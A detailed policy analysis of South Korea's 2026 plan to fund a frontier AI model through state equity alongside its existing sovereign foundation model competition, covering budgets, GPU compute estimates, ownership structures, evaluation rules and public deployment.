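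The concentration argument, taken strictly, also counts against a second track, which uses GPUs that could go to the frontier developer. The number is fairly small. If the two finalists keep about 1,000 GPUs each and the frontier developer gets 10,000, the finalists will have a sixth of the total. Their share of the computing power will be even smaller if the frontier project gets newer chips, as the ministry plans. Skilled engineers may be harder to share, since a company with people in both projects can't add engineers as easily as GPUs.

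Other arguments concerned national security. Ryu called a competitive model a national security and strategic asset. Bae expected the gap between countries with and without frontier AI to grow much wider. According to The Korea Herald, he thought South Korea needed its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations. On 6 October he told parliament that the country needed frontier AI for cybersecurity and for "challenges facing humanity that could not previously be solved", in Lee's translation.

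In a social media post the same day, quoted by the Electronic Times, he said the aim was to build the capacity to lead AI development, with the possibility of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in mind. He also argued that both projects directly affected national safety as well as the economy and science.

The strength of these arguments depends on how good the Korean model turns out to be. Ryu told reporters that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies would be unrealistic, and that a model close to China's best was a more reasonable aim. Researchers can already download strong Chinese models. Another model at about the same level might help Korean scientists, but it is unlikely to solve many problems that the existing ones can't.

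The security case is stronger at that level. A government may not want to defend its networks with a foreign developer's model, even one it can run on its own machines. Chinese companies could also stop publishing the weights of their best models. South Korea would then keep the models it had already downloaded but fall behind with each new release. A Korean developer able to produce models close to the best would be insurance against that, even if its models never ranked first.

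None of this requires a separate program, because under the abandoned plan the two finalists would have worked on the same frontier model for the same reasons, with the same number of GPUs.

### The case for keeping it separate

In his September post, Bae made the best argument for separation based on the projects' purposes. He wrote that "not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model", and that each field needed AI suited to it in cost, speed, security and specialization. Separate programs for frontier models and industry-specific AI would spare companies from dividing their engineers and GPUs between the two, which was a weakness of the 2025 design.

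Bae also wrote that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models, and that officials had to take this seriously. He argued that the foundation model project should next aim for AI that people in the field choose to use, not just a few more benchmark points. This fits his July comment to reporters that good services would matter more than the model itself in an age of AI agents.

The competition has not produced that kind of model so far. The second round mostly rewarded general ability, and the three remaining teams submitted very large models. Kim Kyung-man said in August that the ministry had raised the points for usefulness in the experts' part of the evaluation from 10 to 15 to give practical use more weight, and that the 25 points from actual users served the same purpose.

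However, the stated aim of the third round is also about performance. Bae told parliament that the teams were trying to come close to the open models in use around the world, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*. Ryu wants the frontier project to produce a model close to China's best, which include open models, so the two goals are more alike than the description of two pillars suggests. The difference in purpose will be more convincing if the third-stage evaluation rewards low cost and speed. In early October the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the teams.

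Officials also wanted to keep what the first project had built. Lee reported a concern in government that abandoning the project could damage the skills and the network of companies developed over the previous year. Ryu hoped that its technology and people would feed into the frontier project. This is a good reason to complete the competition, especially since three companies have planned their work around it. If anything, though, it favors the abandoned plan over separation, because that plan would have carried the finalists' experience directly into frontier development. In an open competition, an outside company may win, and the finalists' engineers may have no part in the new model. An unnamed industry official told Nam that any frontier project should be linked to the existing one.

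The fear of favoritism explains the change of plan better than the other reasons do. The ministry already wanted a frontier model in July, as well as models for industry and public services, and it could have pursued both aims with the same two companies. But it couldn't easily give those companies ten times the support they had competed for. Fairness justifies the new open competition. Keeping a second program alongside it makes sense because industry has different needs, provided the program serves them.

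### Han Dong-hoon's objection

The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon rejected the premise that circumstances had changed. He wrote on Facebook on 30 September that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

Officials don't seem to have answered Han directly, but they responded to the same criticism from others. On 2 October a reporter suggested that the government was avoiding responsibility for changing its policy. Ryu replied that a moving target had been part of the project from the start. He said he did not want to avoid the question of trust, and that a government changing its policy must be able to show that new circumstances give it reasonable cause. The cause he gave was that AI had changed faster than anyone expected. Bae gave parliament much the same answer four days later.

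The tenfold increase in GPUs led to the separate project. The moving target explains less than Ryu wanted it to, because it accounts only for changes to goals and tests. It does show that the ministry expected progress in 2025, as Han argued.

It is more plausible that the speed of progress surprised officials, since a government can expect progress without knowing how much computing it will need a year later. But officials haven't said what rate of progress they planned for, so outsiders can't check how wrong the forecast was.

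Bae gave a better explanation in his post, writing that the ministry didn't have enough GPUs to give out when it planned the project, but that public and private investment in them had since grown considerably. The state had to lease chips from two of the contestants in 2025, which supports his account. Even with a good strategy, a project with 10,000 GPUs for one developer would have been very hard to start that summer.

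Still, the ministry could have planned for having more chips despite the shortage in 2025. It could have said in the June 2025 call that the finalists might receive a much larger award once the state had the GPUs. Every company would then have known what it was competing for, and those that stayed away in January 2026 would have had less to complain about. The ministry might even have kept its original plan for the two finalists. Han was right that the strategy had a gap, but the gap was more the lack of a plan for responding to American and Chinese progress than the failure to foresee it.

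## The frontier track: goal, money and chips

At the briefing on 2 October 2026, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the frontier project's goal was to build a model close to China's best. To pay for it, the science ministry plans to buy a share in one developer or group for about 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), and it wants private investors to add a comparable sum. The ministry would spend most of the state's money on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs. In late October it still hadn't decided what kind of company would receive the money.

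### A model close to China's best

A reporter asked Ryu whether the goal was too high, given how much more the large American technology companies spend. He replied that aiming for parity with them would be unrealistic. But according to 안's transcript, he thought South Korea could come close to China's open models, or to its top models, if the state put in about 5 trillion won and private investors matched it. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reported the goal slightly more narrowly, as the level of China's leading open models. The two versions would differ if a Chinese company kept its best model closed.

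The ministry hadn't yet set a number for this. Ryu told reporters he was discussing a specific target with experts, to replace the standard of 95 percent of a frontier model's performance, which he called vague. He also wanted a goal that, once met, would persuade taxpayers that the money had been well spent. No benchmark can measure that, so the ministry will also need a technical target.

The goal is more modest than the project's name suggests. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China and were some months behind the leading American ones. In the July 2025 ranking on the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model just missed the earlier foundation model project's target of 95 percent, so a Korean model close behind it would have missed too. If the gap between Chinese and American models is still about that size, the new goal is slightly lower than the old official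 target, with about ten times as many GPUs per developer. The old target was probably never realistic with the resources available, so I don't fault the ministry for the change.

How close the Korean teams are to their Chinese rivals depends on the test. SK Telecom's A.X K2 was well behind the Chinese models in office work, but Motif 3, built by a startup, had already beaten Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 by nine points on Terminal-Bench. The startup did this in a competition whose second round gave each team fewer than 1,000 GPUs, so matching a given Chinese model on a given test is clearly possible.

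Matching the best Chinese models of the day is harder, because the leading companies release new models every few months. The ministry wants to choose the developer in February 2027 at the earliest, and the developer then has to install chips, collect data and train the model, so it could hardly finish before the second half of the year. A model that reached China's late-2026 level at the end of 2027 would be a year behind. Ryu's description of the goal doesn't include a date, but the more specific target will need one so that the developer can't later choose whichever Chinese model makes its own look best.

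### What the state's money buys

The budget proposal of September 2026 had three items for the frontier model, which 서 reported as follows. The unit costs are simple divisions.

| Item | Amount (billion won) | Share of total | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs of the Vera Rubin class | 3,850 | 82.4% | 385 million won per GPU |
| About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data | 800 | 17.1% | 0.8 won per token |
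| Talent | 25 | 0.5% | |
| Total | 4,675 | 100% | |

Press reports give two different figures because the total, 4.675 trillion won, becomes 4.7 trillion when rounded to one decimal place and 4.6 trillion when the later digits are dropped. *Government to Invest KRW 4.7 Trillion in Developing 'Global Frontier AI'* (Joo, 2026) used the higher figure on 8 September. A month later, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026) used the lower one for the same project. *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026) reported that the final budget of 2 December also had 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent. This is probably the same total with the later digits dropped, not a cut of 100 billion won.

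The talent money may not be part of the equity. Nam lists the expected contents of the equity investment as 3.9 trillion won for GPUs and 800 billion for data, with nothing for talent. The headline totals fit either version, because GPUs and data alone come to 4.65 trillion won, which becomes 4.7 trillion when rounded up and 4.6 trillion when truncated. 장 describes the 25 billion won for talent as a new program for training people in generative AI. A state would normally pay for training through grants, so I think Nam's version is more likely. If so, none of the equity money is earmarked for engineers, though the talent money is only half a percent of the total.

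All three items belong to a 5.59 trillion won budget category for top-tier AI models and technology. The remaining 0.92 trillion or so goes to other research, such as small models that run on a phone and software agents that work on their own. The ministry's budget for AI safety technology almost doubles, from 7.9 to 15.2 billion won, but is still only about a third of one percent of what the ministry plans to spend on the frontier model. The developer may do its own safety work, which that budget wouldn't include.

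The price of 385 million won per GPU, or about $285,000, almost certainly covers much more than the chips. The best comparison is the ministry's GPU program for 2026. 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, gives its purpose as securing GPUs, building the systems around them and supporting their operation. The program costs about 2 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs, including some Vera Rubins. A few days earlier, 최 (2026) called it a data center construction project in *2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹*. The ministry fixed the budget and then negotiated with the three contractors over how many chips they would supply.

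That program works out at 200 million won per GPU, so the 2027 price is nearly twice as high, probably in part because the 2026 order mixes Vera Rubins with other chips. The new price may also include more years of operation or more construction. A frontier developer also has to pay for electricity and maintenance, and if the 385 million won doesn't cover them, the private investors will have to.

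Renting about 1,000 B200s for one team in the third round of the foundation model project cost around 40 billion won, or 40 million won per GPU. If that covers the five months from September to January, the price of one Vera Rubin would rent a B200 for about four years. A Vera Rubin is several times as fast, so buying looks reasonable as long as the developer keeps the chips busy.

At 0.8 won per token, a million tokens of data cost 800,000 won, or nearly $600. A book of 100,000 tokens would cost 80,000 won, several times its bookshop price, so the ministry can't be planning to spend most of this money on ordinary text. Korean developers also don't seem to lack ordinary text, since SK Telecom left about half of its own unused.

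The price makes more sense for material that experts write or check for the purpose, such as worked solutions to hard problems or records of people completing long computer tasks. Motif bought similar specialist data and got the best score of any Korean team in agent work. The ministry's budget for frontier data rises from 30 billion won in 2026 to 800 billion won in 2027, almost 27 times as much, while its GPU budget doesn't quite double. Data spending therefore changes the most in proportion, although nearly all the public discussion has been about chips.

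Even if all 25 billion won went on salaries, it would employ only 50 researchers for a year, assuming 500 million won each. In 2025 only Upstage applied for state money to hire researchers from abroad, which suggests that money wasn't the main obstacle to foreign hiring for the other developers. But such a small budget leaves the developer to find and pay for most of its own staff, while the two finalists of the foundation model project will be competing for the same people.

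The developer can start before the new chips arrive. According to 장, the government plans to begin with 7,000 GPUs it already has, add 8,000 rented from private companies and then obtain the 10,000 Vera Rubins. It isn't clear how many of the first 15,000 GPUs would go to the frontier developer rather than to other users.

### How much computing 10,000 GPUs provide

A rough estimate of the computing available for training is the number of GPUs multiplied by their rated speed, their utilization (the share of that speed they actually achieve) and the training time. The ministry hasn't published its own estimate, and two of these inputs have to be assumed.

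- **Number of GPUs:** 10,000, from the budget proposal.
- **Speed:** 35 quadrillion operations a second for a Vera Rubin, from the headline of 최's June article. The headline doesn't state the precision, which makes a large difference. A chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits, and a speed this high almost certainly refers to 4-bit numbers. Developers usually train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so about 17.5 quadrillion is a better starting point.
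- **Utilization:** unknown, but SK Telecom's training run gives some guidance, as explained below.
- **Time:** 90 days of continuous training, an assumption. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 for about 70.

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per token. A.X K2 has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens in its main training phase, which therefore took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 860,000 GPU-hours, that averages 0.52 quadrillion operations a second per GPU. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 quadrillion with 16-bit numbers and 4.5 quadrillion with 8-bit ones. SK Telecom therefore got 23 percent of the rated speed if it used 16-bit numbers, or 12 percent if it used 8-bit ones.

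| Case | Speed per GPU (quadrillion a second) | Utilization | Operations in 90 days | Compared with A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5 | 12% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 100 times |
| Middle | 17.5 | 25% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 210 times |
| High | 35 | 40% | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 670 times |

The high case assumes that the developer can train well with 4-bit numbers and keep 10,000 GPUs much busier than SK Telecom kept 512, which I doubt for a first attempt. Larger clusters are also harder to use efficiently, because the chips spend more time exchanging results and failures are more frequent. But even in the low case, the developer would have 100 times the computing that went into A.X K2.

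It is also a lot compared with what Chinese developers have reported using. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which by the same rule took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Korean cluster could do that in less than a day in the middle case. The best Chinese models of late 2026 probably took more. A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the cluster about two and a half days in the middle case and five in the low one.

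These comparisons cover only the main training run. A developer also needs computing to test ideas on smaller models first, restart failed runs, generate training text with other models, do reinforcement learning and, unless someone else does it, serve the finished model to users. Still, by this estimate, one ordinary training run would not use the cluster's whole capacity. To use up the middle figure on 20 trillion tokens, a model would need about 2.8 trillion active parameters, more than 80 times as many as A.X K2.

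The extra computing would probably do more good in reinforcement learning. SK Telecom blamed A.X K2's weak agent work on having done little of it, and this is also where Chinese models are furthest ahead of most Korean ones. Reinforcement learning on long tasks needs a lot of computing because the model has to attempt each task many times. It also needs well-designed tasks and reliable ways to check the answers, which some of the 800 billion won for data could pay for.

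The chips are a good match for Ryu's goal, so if the developer misses it, a lack of GPUs probably won't be the main reason. But Chinese companies are also adding computing power, and the relevant comparison is with what they will have in 2027 and 2028.

A developer with good access to the 15,000 interim GPUs could train a competitive model before the first Vera Rubin chips arrive. If all of the interim GPUs ran at the speed SK Telecom got from its B200s, they would provide about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, nearly 40 times what it took to train A.X K2.

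Ryu was right to rule out parity with the American companies. Amazon alone planned more than $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. Not all of that is for AI, but at this rate Amazon spends the equivalent of the Korean state's $3.48 billion in less than a week.

### How the equity would work

The ministry chose equity over a grant mainly to answer the charge that it was favoring particular companies. According to Nam, Ryu also said equity would let the public share in the returns. That requires the developer to become worth more than its investors put in. If the state pays 4.7 trillion won for half of a company that is later worth 20 trillion, the state's half is worth 10 trillion. If the company fails, the state loses its money as it would with a grant, though it may recover something from selling the chips.

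A company that mostly owns GPUs will find it harder to earn a return, because chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out. If the GPUs lost all their value evenly over five years, the company would have to earn 770 billion won a year just to cover that loss. The ministry can reasonably argue that a national security asset is worth having even if it loses money, but then it shouldn't count on returns for the public.

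The ministry plans to take the money from the Future Response Fund, a new state fund for smoothing out swings in tax revenue and making long-term investments. According to 이, the growth account, one of the fund's five, covers AI, strategic technologies and research, and can make loans and buy shares as well as pay grants. That makes it suitable for an equity investment. 김 (2026) reported in *AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은* that the government planned to spend 45.4 trillion won from the whole fund in 2027. The frontier project would take about a tenth of that.

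The size of the private contribution is much less clear. Ryu spoke of private investment "corresponding" to the state's, which most people would take to mean about the same amount, for a total of around 9.4 trillion won. But in parliament on 23 October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha described a project with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private. In 서's report of the exchange, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon neither confirmed nor disputed those numbers. They add up to 16 trillion won, or nearly $12 billion at the exchange rate in Nam's article.

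Who controls the company depends partly on which of those two versions applies, and on whether the money goes into a new special purpose company or an existing one. The table shows how ownership would be divided in four hypothetical cases if every investor paid the same price per share. Equal matching means the state and new private investors each put in 4.7 trillion won.

| Company receiving the money | State | New private investors | Existing owners |
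|---|---|---|---|
| Special purpose company, equal matching | 50% | 50% | none |
| Special purpose company, 5 trillion public and 11 trillion private | 31% | 69% | none |
| Existing company worth 20 trillion won, equal matching | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| Startup worth 1 trillion won, equal matching | 45% | 45% | 10% |

If the state and private investors put equal amounts into a special purpose company, the state would own half and could block any decision that needed a majority. On Park's numbers, the private investors would firmly control it. In a large existing company, the state would own a small part of the whole business, including parts unrelated to AI. In a startup, the existing owners would be left with a tenth of the company.

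The best practical argument for a special purpose company is that it gives the state a share in the frontier model and lets a startup contribute engineers and know-how without handing over the rest of its business. Valuing those contributions would be difficult. If Motif or Upstage brought a trained model and a hundred engineers instead of cash, someone would have to decide how many shares they were worth, and the private investors paying cash would want that number to be low.

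Officials avoided committing to a special purpose company. Ryu said on 2 October that people had naturally assumed there would be one because the state was buying equity. Three weeks later Bae told Park that the ministry was still discussing whether to use one or invest another way. Park worried that a company with 16 trillion won of capital would amount to a monopoly for a favored group. That concentration comes from backing a single developer and would exist under any legal form, though a special purpose company makes it more visible.

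Because the state is buying equity, the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to carry out a financial review. Ryu warned that the review would take considerable time for an investment of this size. Even so, he hoped to invite applications as soon as parliament approved the budget in December and choose the developer as early as February. That leaves two or three months for companies to form a group, raise trillions of won in private money and pass both the ministry's evaluation and the bank's review. I expect either the timetable to slip or the ministry to choose a developer before the financing is complete.

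The bank and the ministry will also be looking for somewhat conflicting things. In a financial review, a bank usually judges whether an investor is likely to get the money back. The ministry wants a strategic asset and accepts that the model won't be the best in the world. The bank might therefore prefer a company with a sound business plan and a mediocre research team to one with a brilliant research team and no customers. The ministry will have to decide in advance how much the bank's opinion counts.

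### Who may apply

Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, described the competition as a new contest for funding, open to companies beyond the current finalists. So Naver Cloud, NC AI and Motif could return, and Kakao and KT could enter after missing out in 2025. Ryu wants both startups and large companies to have a fair chance.

The ministry has in mind a main company, which it calls an anchor, with other companies around it. Ryu said the ministry had not decided which kind of company could be the anchor or how the others would join. It also hadn't seriously considered whether to allow foreign investors. This matters if the project needs 11 trillion won of private money, which would be much harder to raise without them. Letting them in would raise the question of how independent a "sovereign" model is when foreigners own part of its developer.

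The finalists of the foundation model project can choose to join the frontier project or concentrate on industry, according to Nam. They might also get some preference in the selection. In a question-and-answer session that 이 also reported, Ryu said that if the ministry favors the finalists, it has to consider fairness to an outside company with better technology. I think the simplest solution would be to count the third-stage evaluation results as evidence of ability, alongside whatever evidence the outsiders can offer, and give no bonus points for having taken part.

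The schedule complicates even that. The ministry plans to invite applications in December, but the third-stage evaluation won't end until about mid-February. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would have to apply, or at least choose partners, before knowing which two of them are finalists. An AI expert who had served as a judge in the foundation model project said this was bound to confuse the participating companies.

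The matching requirement is a further problem for startups. Ryu's promise of a fair chance doesn't help a company that can't bring several trillion won, and very few Korean startups could. They would probably have to join a group led by a conglomerate or a large investor. The ministry could avoid this by choosing the research team first and then helping it raise the money, but nothing officials have said suggests that they plan to.

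### What a company would gain

In the 14 October column *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, 유 (2026) complained that companies still couldn't tell what to expect from the project. The government had announced 4.7 trillion won but had not outlined how it would choose or support companies.

The ministry had already given its answer, which was mainly about procedure, at the 2 October briefing. Choi Dong-won, the official in charge of AI infrastructure policy, said that the ministry couldn't announce the details until parliament had settled the budget, and that it would use the remaining time to improve the design. Nam, however, reported from the same briefing that the ministry planned to publish an outline of the application criteria later that month. Officials said they were considering incentives for the two finalists but offered nothing similar to other companies.

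That explains the missing rules, but the objection isn't only about them. The most obvious benefit is the chips. A company that had to leave half its training text unused for lack of computing power would surely want 10,000 GPUs, and so would a startup like Motif. In return, though, a company has to find matching money, accept the state as a large shareholder and put its best engineers on a model that may never make a profit.

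The offer is less attractive to a company that can get chips without the state. 변 (2026) reported in *네이버, 브룩필드와 90억달러 AI 인프라 계약…AI 팩토리 본격 추진* that Naver completed a contract with the investment firm Brookfield on 27 October. Brookfield will set up a special purpose company and put up to $9 billion into GPUs and data centers. The contract also met the last condition for Nvidia to invest $1 billion in Naver. The full $9 billion is about 12 trillion won, more than two and a half times the state's planned equity and slightly more than the private contribution Park mentioned.

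The Naver deal shows that private investors will put this much money into Korean AI, which makes 11 trillion won less far-fetched. But they are paying for data centers, which can earn rent from many customers no matter who has the best model. Investors in the frontier project would be betting on one model, and Ryu's goal makes that bet harder to sell because most customers can already download a Chinese model of about the quality he is aiming for. A Korean model would have to make money from customers who can't or won't use Chinese ones, such as the armed forces, government offices and some banks, or by working better in Korean.

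The state could improve the offer by promising to buy the result. In *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, 김 (2026) quotes Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, as saying that the government must be the first customer of Korean AI companies. He was talking about startups and commercial services in general, but the argument applies even more strongly to a frontier model with few natural buyers. If the state committed to buying a certain amount over several years, private investors would have some income to plan around and the Korea Development Bank would have something to assess.

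Ko also asked the government to publish its GPU allocation rules early and to reserve some GPUs for smaller companies and university laboratories. Early publication would help frontier applicants too, because a company can only judge whether the project is worth joining if it knows how many of the 10,000 Vera Rubins it would control, for how long, and whether it would have to share any it wasn't using.

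Park raised the opposite worry in parliament, that the government would press companies into contributing to the 11 trillion won. Large Korean companies depend on the state for licenses and contracts, so they might find it hard to refuse. Bae's reported reply addressed favoritism but not this worry. Clear terms would help with both Park's worry and 유's complaint, because outsiders could see what companies stood to gain and more easily tell whether they had joined willingly.

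## The second track: the existing project and the use of Korean models in industry

Jie described the second track as "a separate effort to deploy Korean models across industries", which sounds like a program for customers such as factories, hospitals and government offices. The science ministry focused instead on developers in its written explanation on the night of 2 October 2026. It said the foundation model project would choose two finalists in February 2027 and go on to a fourth round of support, as originally planned.

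The descriptions are consistent if the competition supplies the models and the deployment effort gets people to use them. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said much the same when he promised to expand industry's use of the project's existing models.

The competition and the use of Korean models in industry could each exist without the other. A hospital can adapt any good Korean model, including one from a company that lost the competition or never entered it, and giving two developers more GPUs doesn't get factories to use their models. The competition has teams, chips and an end date, while deployment so far consists mostly of programs that began before the ministry announced the split.

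### The third-stage evaluation

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage began the third round in September 2026 and will work on it until the end of January 2027. Ryu expects the evaluation to finish around mid-February. Some reports give an end-of-2026 date, which matches what he expected in January 2026, but the ministry has since settled on February.

Choi Dong-won, the AI infrastructure official, based his estimate of 40 billion won per team on a six-month lease of about 1,000 B200 GPUs, according to 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

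In late November, more than halfway through the round, the ministry still hadn't confirmed how it would judge the models. Ryu had said in October that once the criteria were final, the companies would sign a statement that they understood them. That is a sensible precaution after Motif's formal objection, but it comes too late to help a team decide in September what to train for.

The 40, 35 and 25-point split may change, as the ministry was reviewing it in August. iNews24 reported that participating companies wanted benchmarks to count for less. One company's representative argued that even a fairly small model could raise its score by focusing on one particular benchmark.

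The weight given to benchmarks could decide which teams remain in the program. In the second round, Upstage scored highest of the three teams on benchmarks but lowest on the expert and user evaluations combined. If benchmarks had counted for less than about 28 points, with the other parts scaled up in proportion, LG would have overtaken Upstage for second place. The teams have a direct interest in the rules the ministry is discussing with them.

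Several academics and industry experts also made proposals, which iNews24 collected on 1 September. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, thought a foreign index should serve only as a pass mark or count for 20 to 30 percent of the score. The Artificial Analysis index was already within that range in the second round, where it counted for 25 points out of 100.

His other proposal, which would change more, was for evaluators to measure usability with reproducible numbers, such as response time, the cost of running the model, how well it works with software tools, and the results of trials in industry and public bodies. A test like that would suit the second track well. Park Seung-hee, an executive at Nara Knowledge Information, added that users' opinions also depend on the interface and outside tools, so evaluators should record exactly which version and system they tested.

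The ministry seems to be moving in this direction. ZDNet Korea reported in August that the third round would seriously assess how usable the models are and how well they suit real workplaces, and that ordinary companies would be able to use them. Tight schedules and the burden of running such large models had limited outside access until then.

### Blind testing

On 3 November 김 reported that the ministry and the teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names in the user tests. The ministry had kept the names visible in both earlier rounds because it thought users could identify a model from its answers to a few prompts anyway. A determined user could do this, but most people probably wouldn't try.

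The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, then advertised for a cloud provider to host an advance "blind" test of the models' abilities. ZDNet Korea described the conditions on 24 November:

- The provider must supply GPUs at least as good as Nvidia's H200, with 2,256 gigabytes of GPU memory in total, for 12 consecutive days.
- The system must be able to run models with between 300 billion and 1 trillion parameters.
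- The test set and the model weights must stay in a South Korean data center, on a network with no access to the internet.
- The provider can't be one of the competing teams or their affiliates.

The contract ends on 31 December, a month before the third round ends, so this test can't cover the finished models. It may be a rehearsal or an early check.

"Blind" could mean hiding the developers' names or keeping the test set on an isolated network. Hiding the names protects a user test from brand bias, which Motif had complained about. Isolating the test set mainly stops the questions from leaking to the teams, which makes it harder to train for the test. The tender doesn't specify which approach the ministry will adopt in February, and the ministry could adopt both.

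The hardware requirements suggest that the evaluators expect very large models. A trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers need 2,000 gigabytes, which would just fit on the specified hardware. Upstage's second-round model is below the stated range. Industrial customers want smaller models, but a developer can use a large model to train them.

### What the two finalists get

Under the original plan, the finalists could expect continued state support in 2027. Accounts differ on whether each can still expect about 1,000 GPUs.

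At the 2 October briefing, Ryu said the ministry would definitely choose two finalists. But according to 안's transcript, he added that it was still considering whether to support them as planned or differently, to suit the new policy. According to the written explanation issued that night, the planned fourth round of support would go ahead, and ZDNet Korea took this to include GPUs.

The written statement is the later and more formal of the two, so the finalists will probably get GPUs in 2027, but the figure of 1,000 each is not yet certain.

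By Choi's estimate, leasing 2,000 B200s for a full year would cost about 160 billion won, around 4 percent of what the ministry plans to spend on GPUs for the frontier project. The purpose is harder to justify than the cost. If the finalists use the chips only to train a larger general model, the fourth round will add little to the use of AI in industry. The ministry could require them to use part of the computing to build versions of their models for particular customers.

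What the finalists get may also depend on whether they choose the frontier project or industry. The incentive Ryu was considering could apply to either. An incentive for industry would be easier to defend because it wouldn't give the finalists an advantage in the contest for 4.7 trillion won.

A company that specializes avoids the frontier project's conditions on private money and state ownership, but it has to earn its money from customers. Ryu's answer does not rule out a company both specializing and taking part in the frontier project.

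Upstage has the strongest reason to specialize. As a startup, it would struggle to lead a frontier bid, and its second-round model needs less computing per token than SK Telecom's. SK Telecom could more easily raise money for the frontier project but has more commitments elsewhere. *'독파모 평가 1위' 이어 '모두의 AI'까지…SKT, 정부 AI 사업서 '존재감'* (안, 2026) found that SK Telecom was the only company to lead a team in the foundation model project, the AI for All service and the contest for a cybersecurity model.

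The team eliminated in February will lose its state GPUs but may keep its customers. After Motif's elimination in August, Ryu declined to offer it help beyond the programs open to everyone. Ten days later, two of the three groups the ministry chose to run AI for All were planning to use Motif's model.

### What the track should deliver

The teams are still aiming to match the performance of widely used open-weight models, and the project keeps its 95 percent performance target. Officials don't seem to have set a comparable target for use, such as the number of hospitals running a Korean model or the share of public office work done with one.

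The 2027 budget has some money for industry models outside the competition. Parliament approved 800 billion won for three large projects, according to 김. One is to develop physical AI, models that work with machines in the physical world, for manufacturing and defense. The other two cover data center technology and new AI chips. There is no sign yet that the physical AI developers have to start from one of the competition's models.

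The government's own AI platform for civil servants best shows how far Korean models have got. The government began building it in May 2025 and started trials that November. Central and local government can share its models and GPUs, and the plan is for AI agents to take over some administrative tasks.

In *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니*, 서 (2026) published a list of the models that an opposition lawmaker's office had obtained from the science ministry. Samsung SDS supplies five and Naver Cloud six. Four of the 11 are Korean:

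- Upstage's Solar Open 2
- LG AI Research's K-EXAONE
- Samsung's own model
- a government version of Naver's HyperCLOVA X

The other seven are foreign or built on foreign models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron. OpenAI's gpt-oss appears twice because both suppliers offer it.

The list is modest progress for the competition, since two of its three remaining teams have a model in government use. SK Telecom, which had the highest score in August, has none on the list. The number of models is also a poor measure of use, because civil servants may do most of their work with one or two of them.

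The foreign models are a smaller security risk than one might expect from their number, because they come from open-weight families that the government can run on its own machines. On quality, an AI industry source told 서 that Korean models were preferable but couldn't realistically replace the foreign ones yet. The ministry could measure the track's success by checking every few months how close Korean models are to replacing them.

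### AI for All

AI for All is the largest planned use of Korean models. The ministry wants everyone in the country to have access to a chatbot and agents that can do tasks such as booking an appointment. In *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, Nam (2026) reported that on 28 August the ministry chose three groups from six applicants. The groups are due to start on 15 December.

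| Leader | Ways to use it | Korean models planned |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | App, phone calls and text messages | A.X K2, Solar Open 2, Motif 3, K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| KT | App, television, the Daum portal and partner sites | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 |
| Kakao | The KakaoTalk messenger | Kanana, EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 |

The rules for the public's AI directly create demand for Korean models. According to *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* (박, 2026), applicants had to use at least 80 percent Korean models, scored higher for using more, and could use foreign models only where no Korean one would do. The government's own platform for civil servants currently falls well short of that standard, at least by number of models.

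Each group has to use other companies' models as well as its own. This helps developers without a large consumer business, such as Upstage and Motif, which would have struggled to reach millions of people by themselves.

Some of the services go beyond chat. 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수*, reported that SK Telecom planned to let people obtain 83 kinds of official certificate and find a doctor based on their medical history. In August, SK Telecom's model was weakest at agent work. Issuing a certificate is a much narrower task than those in the benchmarks, so the model may cope, but mistakes would matter more than in a conversation.

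The state is lending the groups 512 B200 GPUs in 2026, with 256 for the top-ranked applicant and 128 for each of the others. That is roughly one GPU for every 100,000 people in South Korea, and the same number that SK Telecom used to train A.X K2. The companies can add their own GPUs, but if the service becomes popular, the cost of answering each question will matter a great deal, which gives developers a practical reason to make their models smaller.

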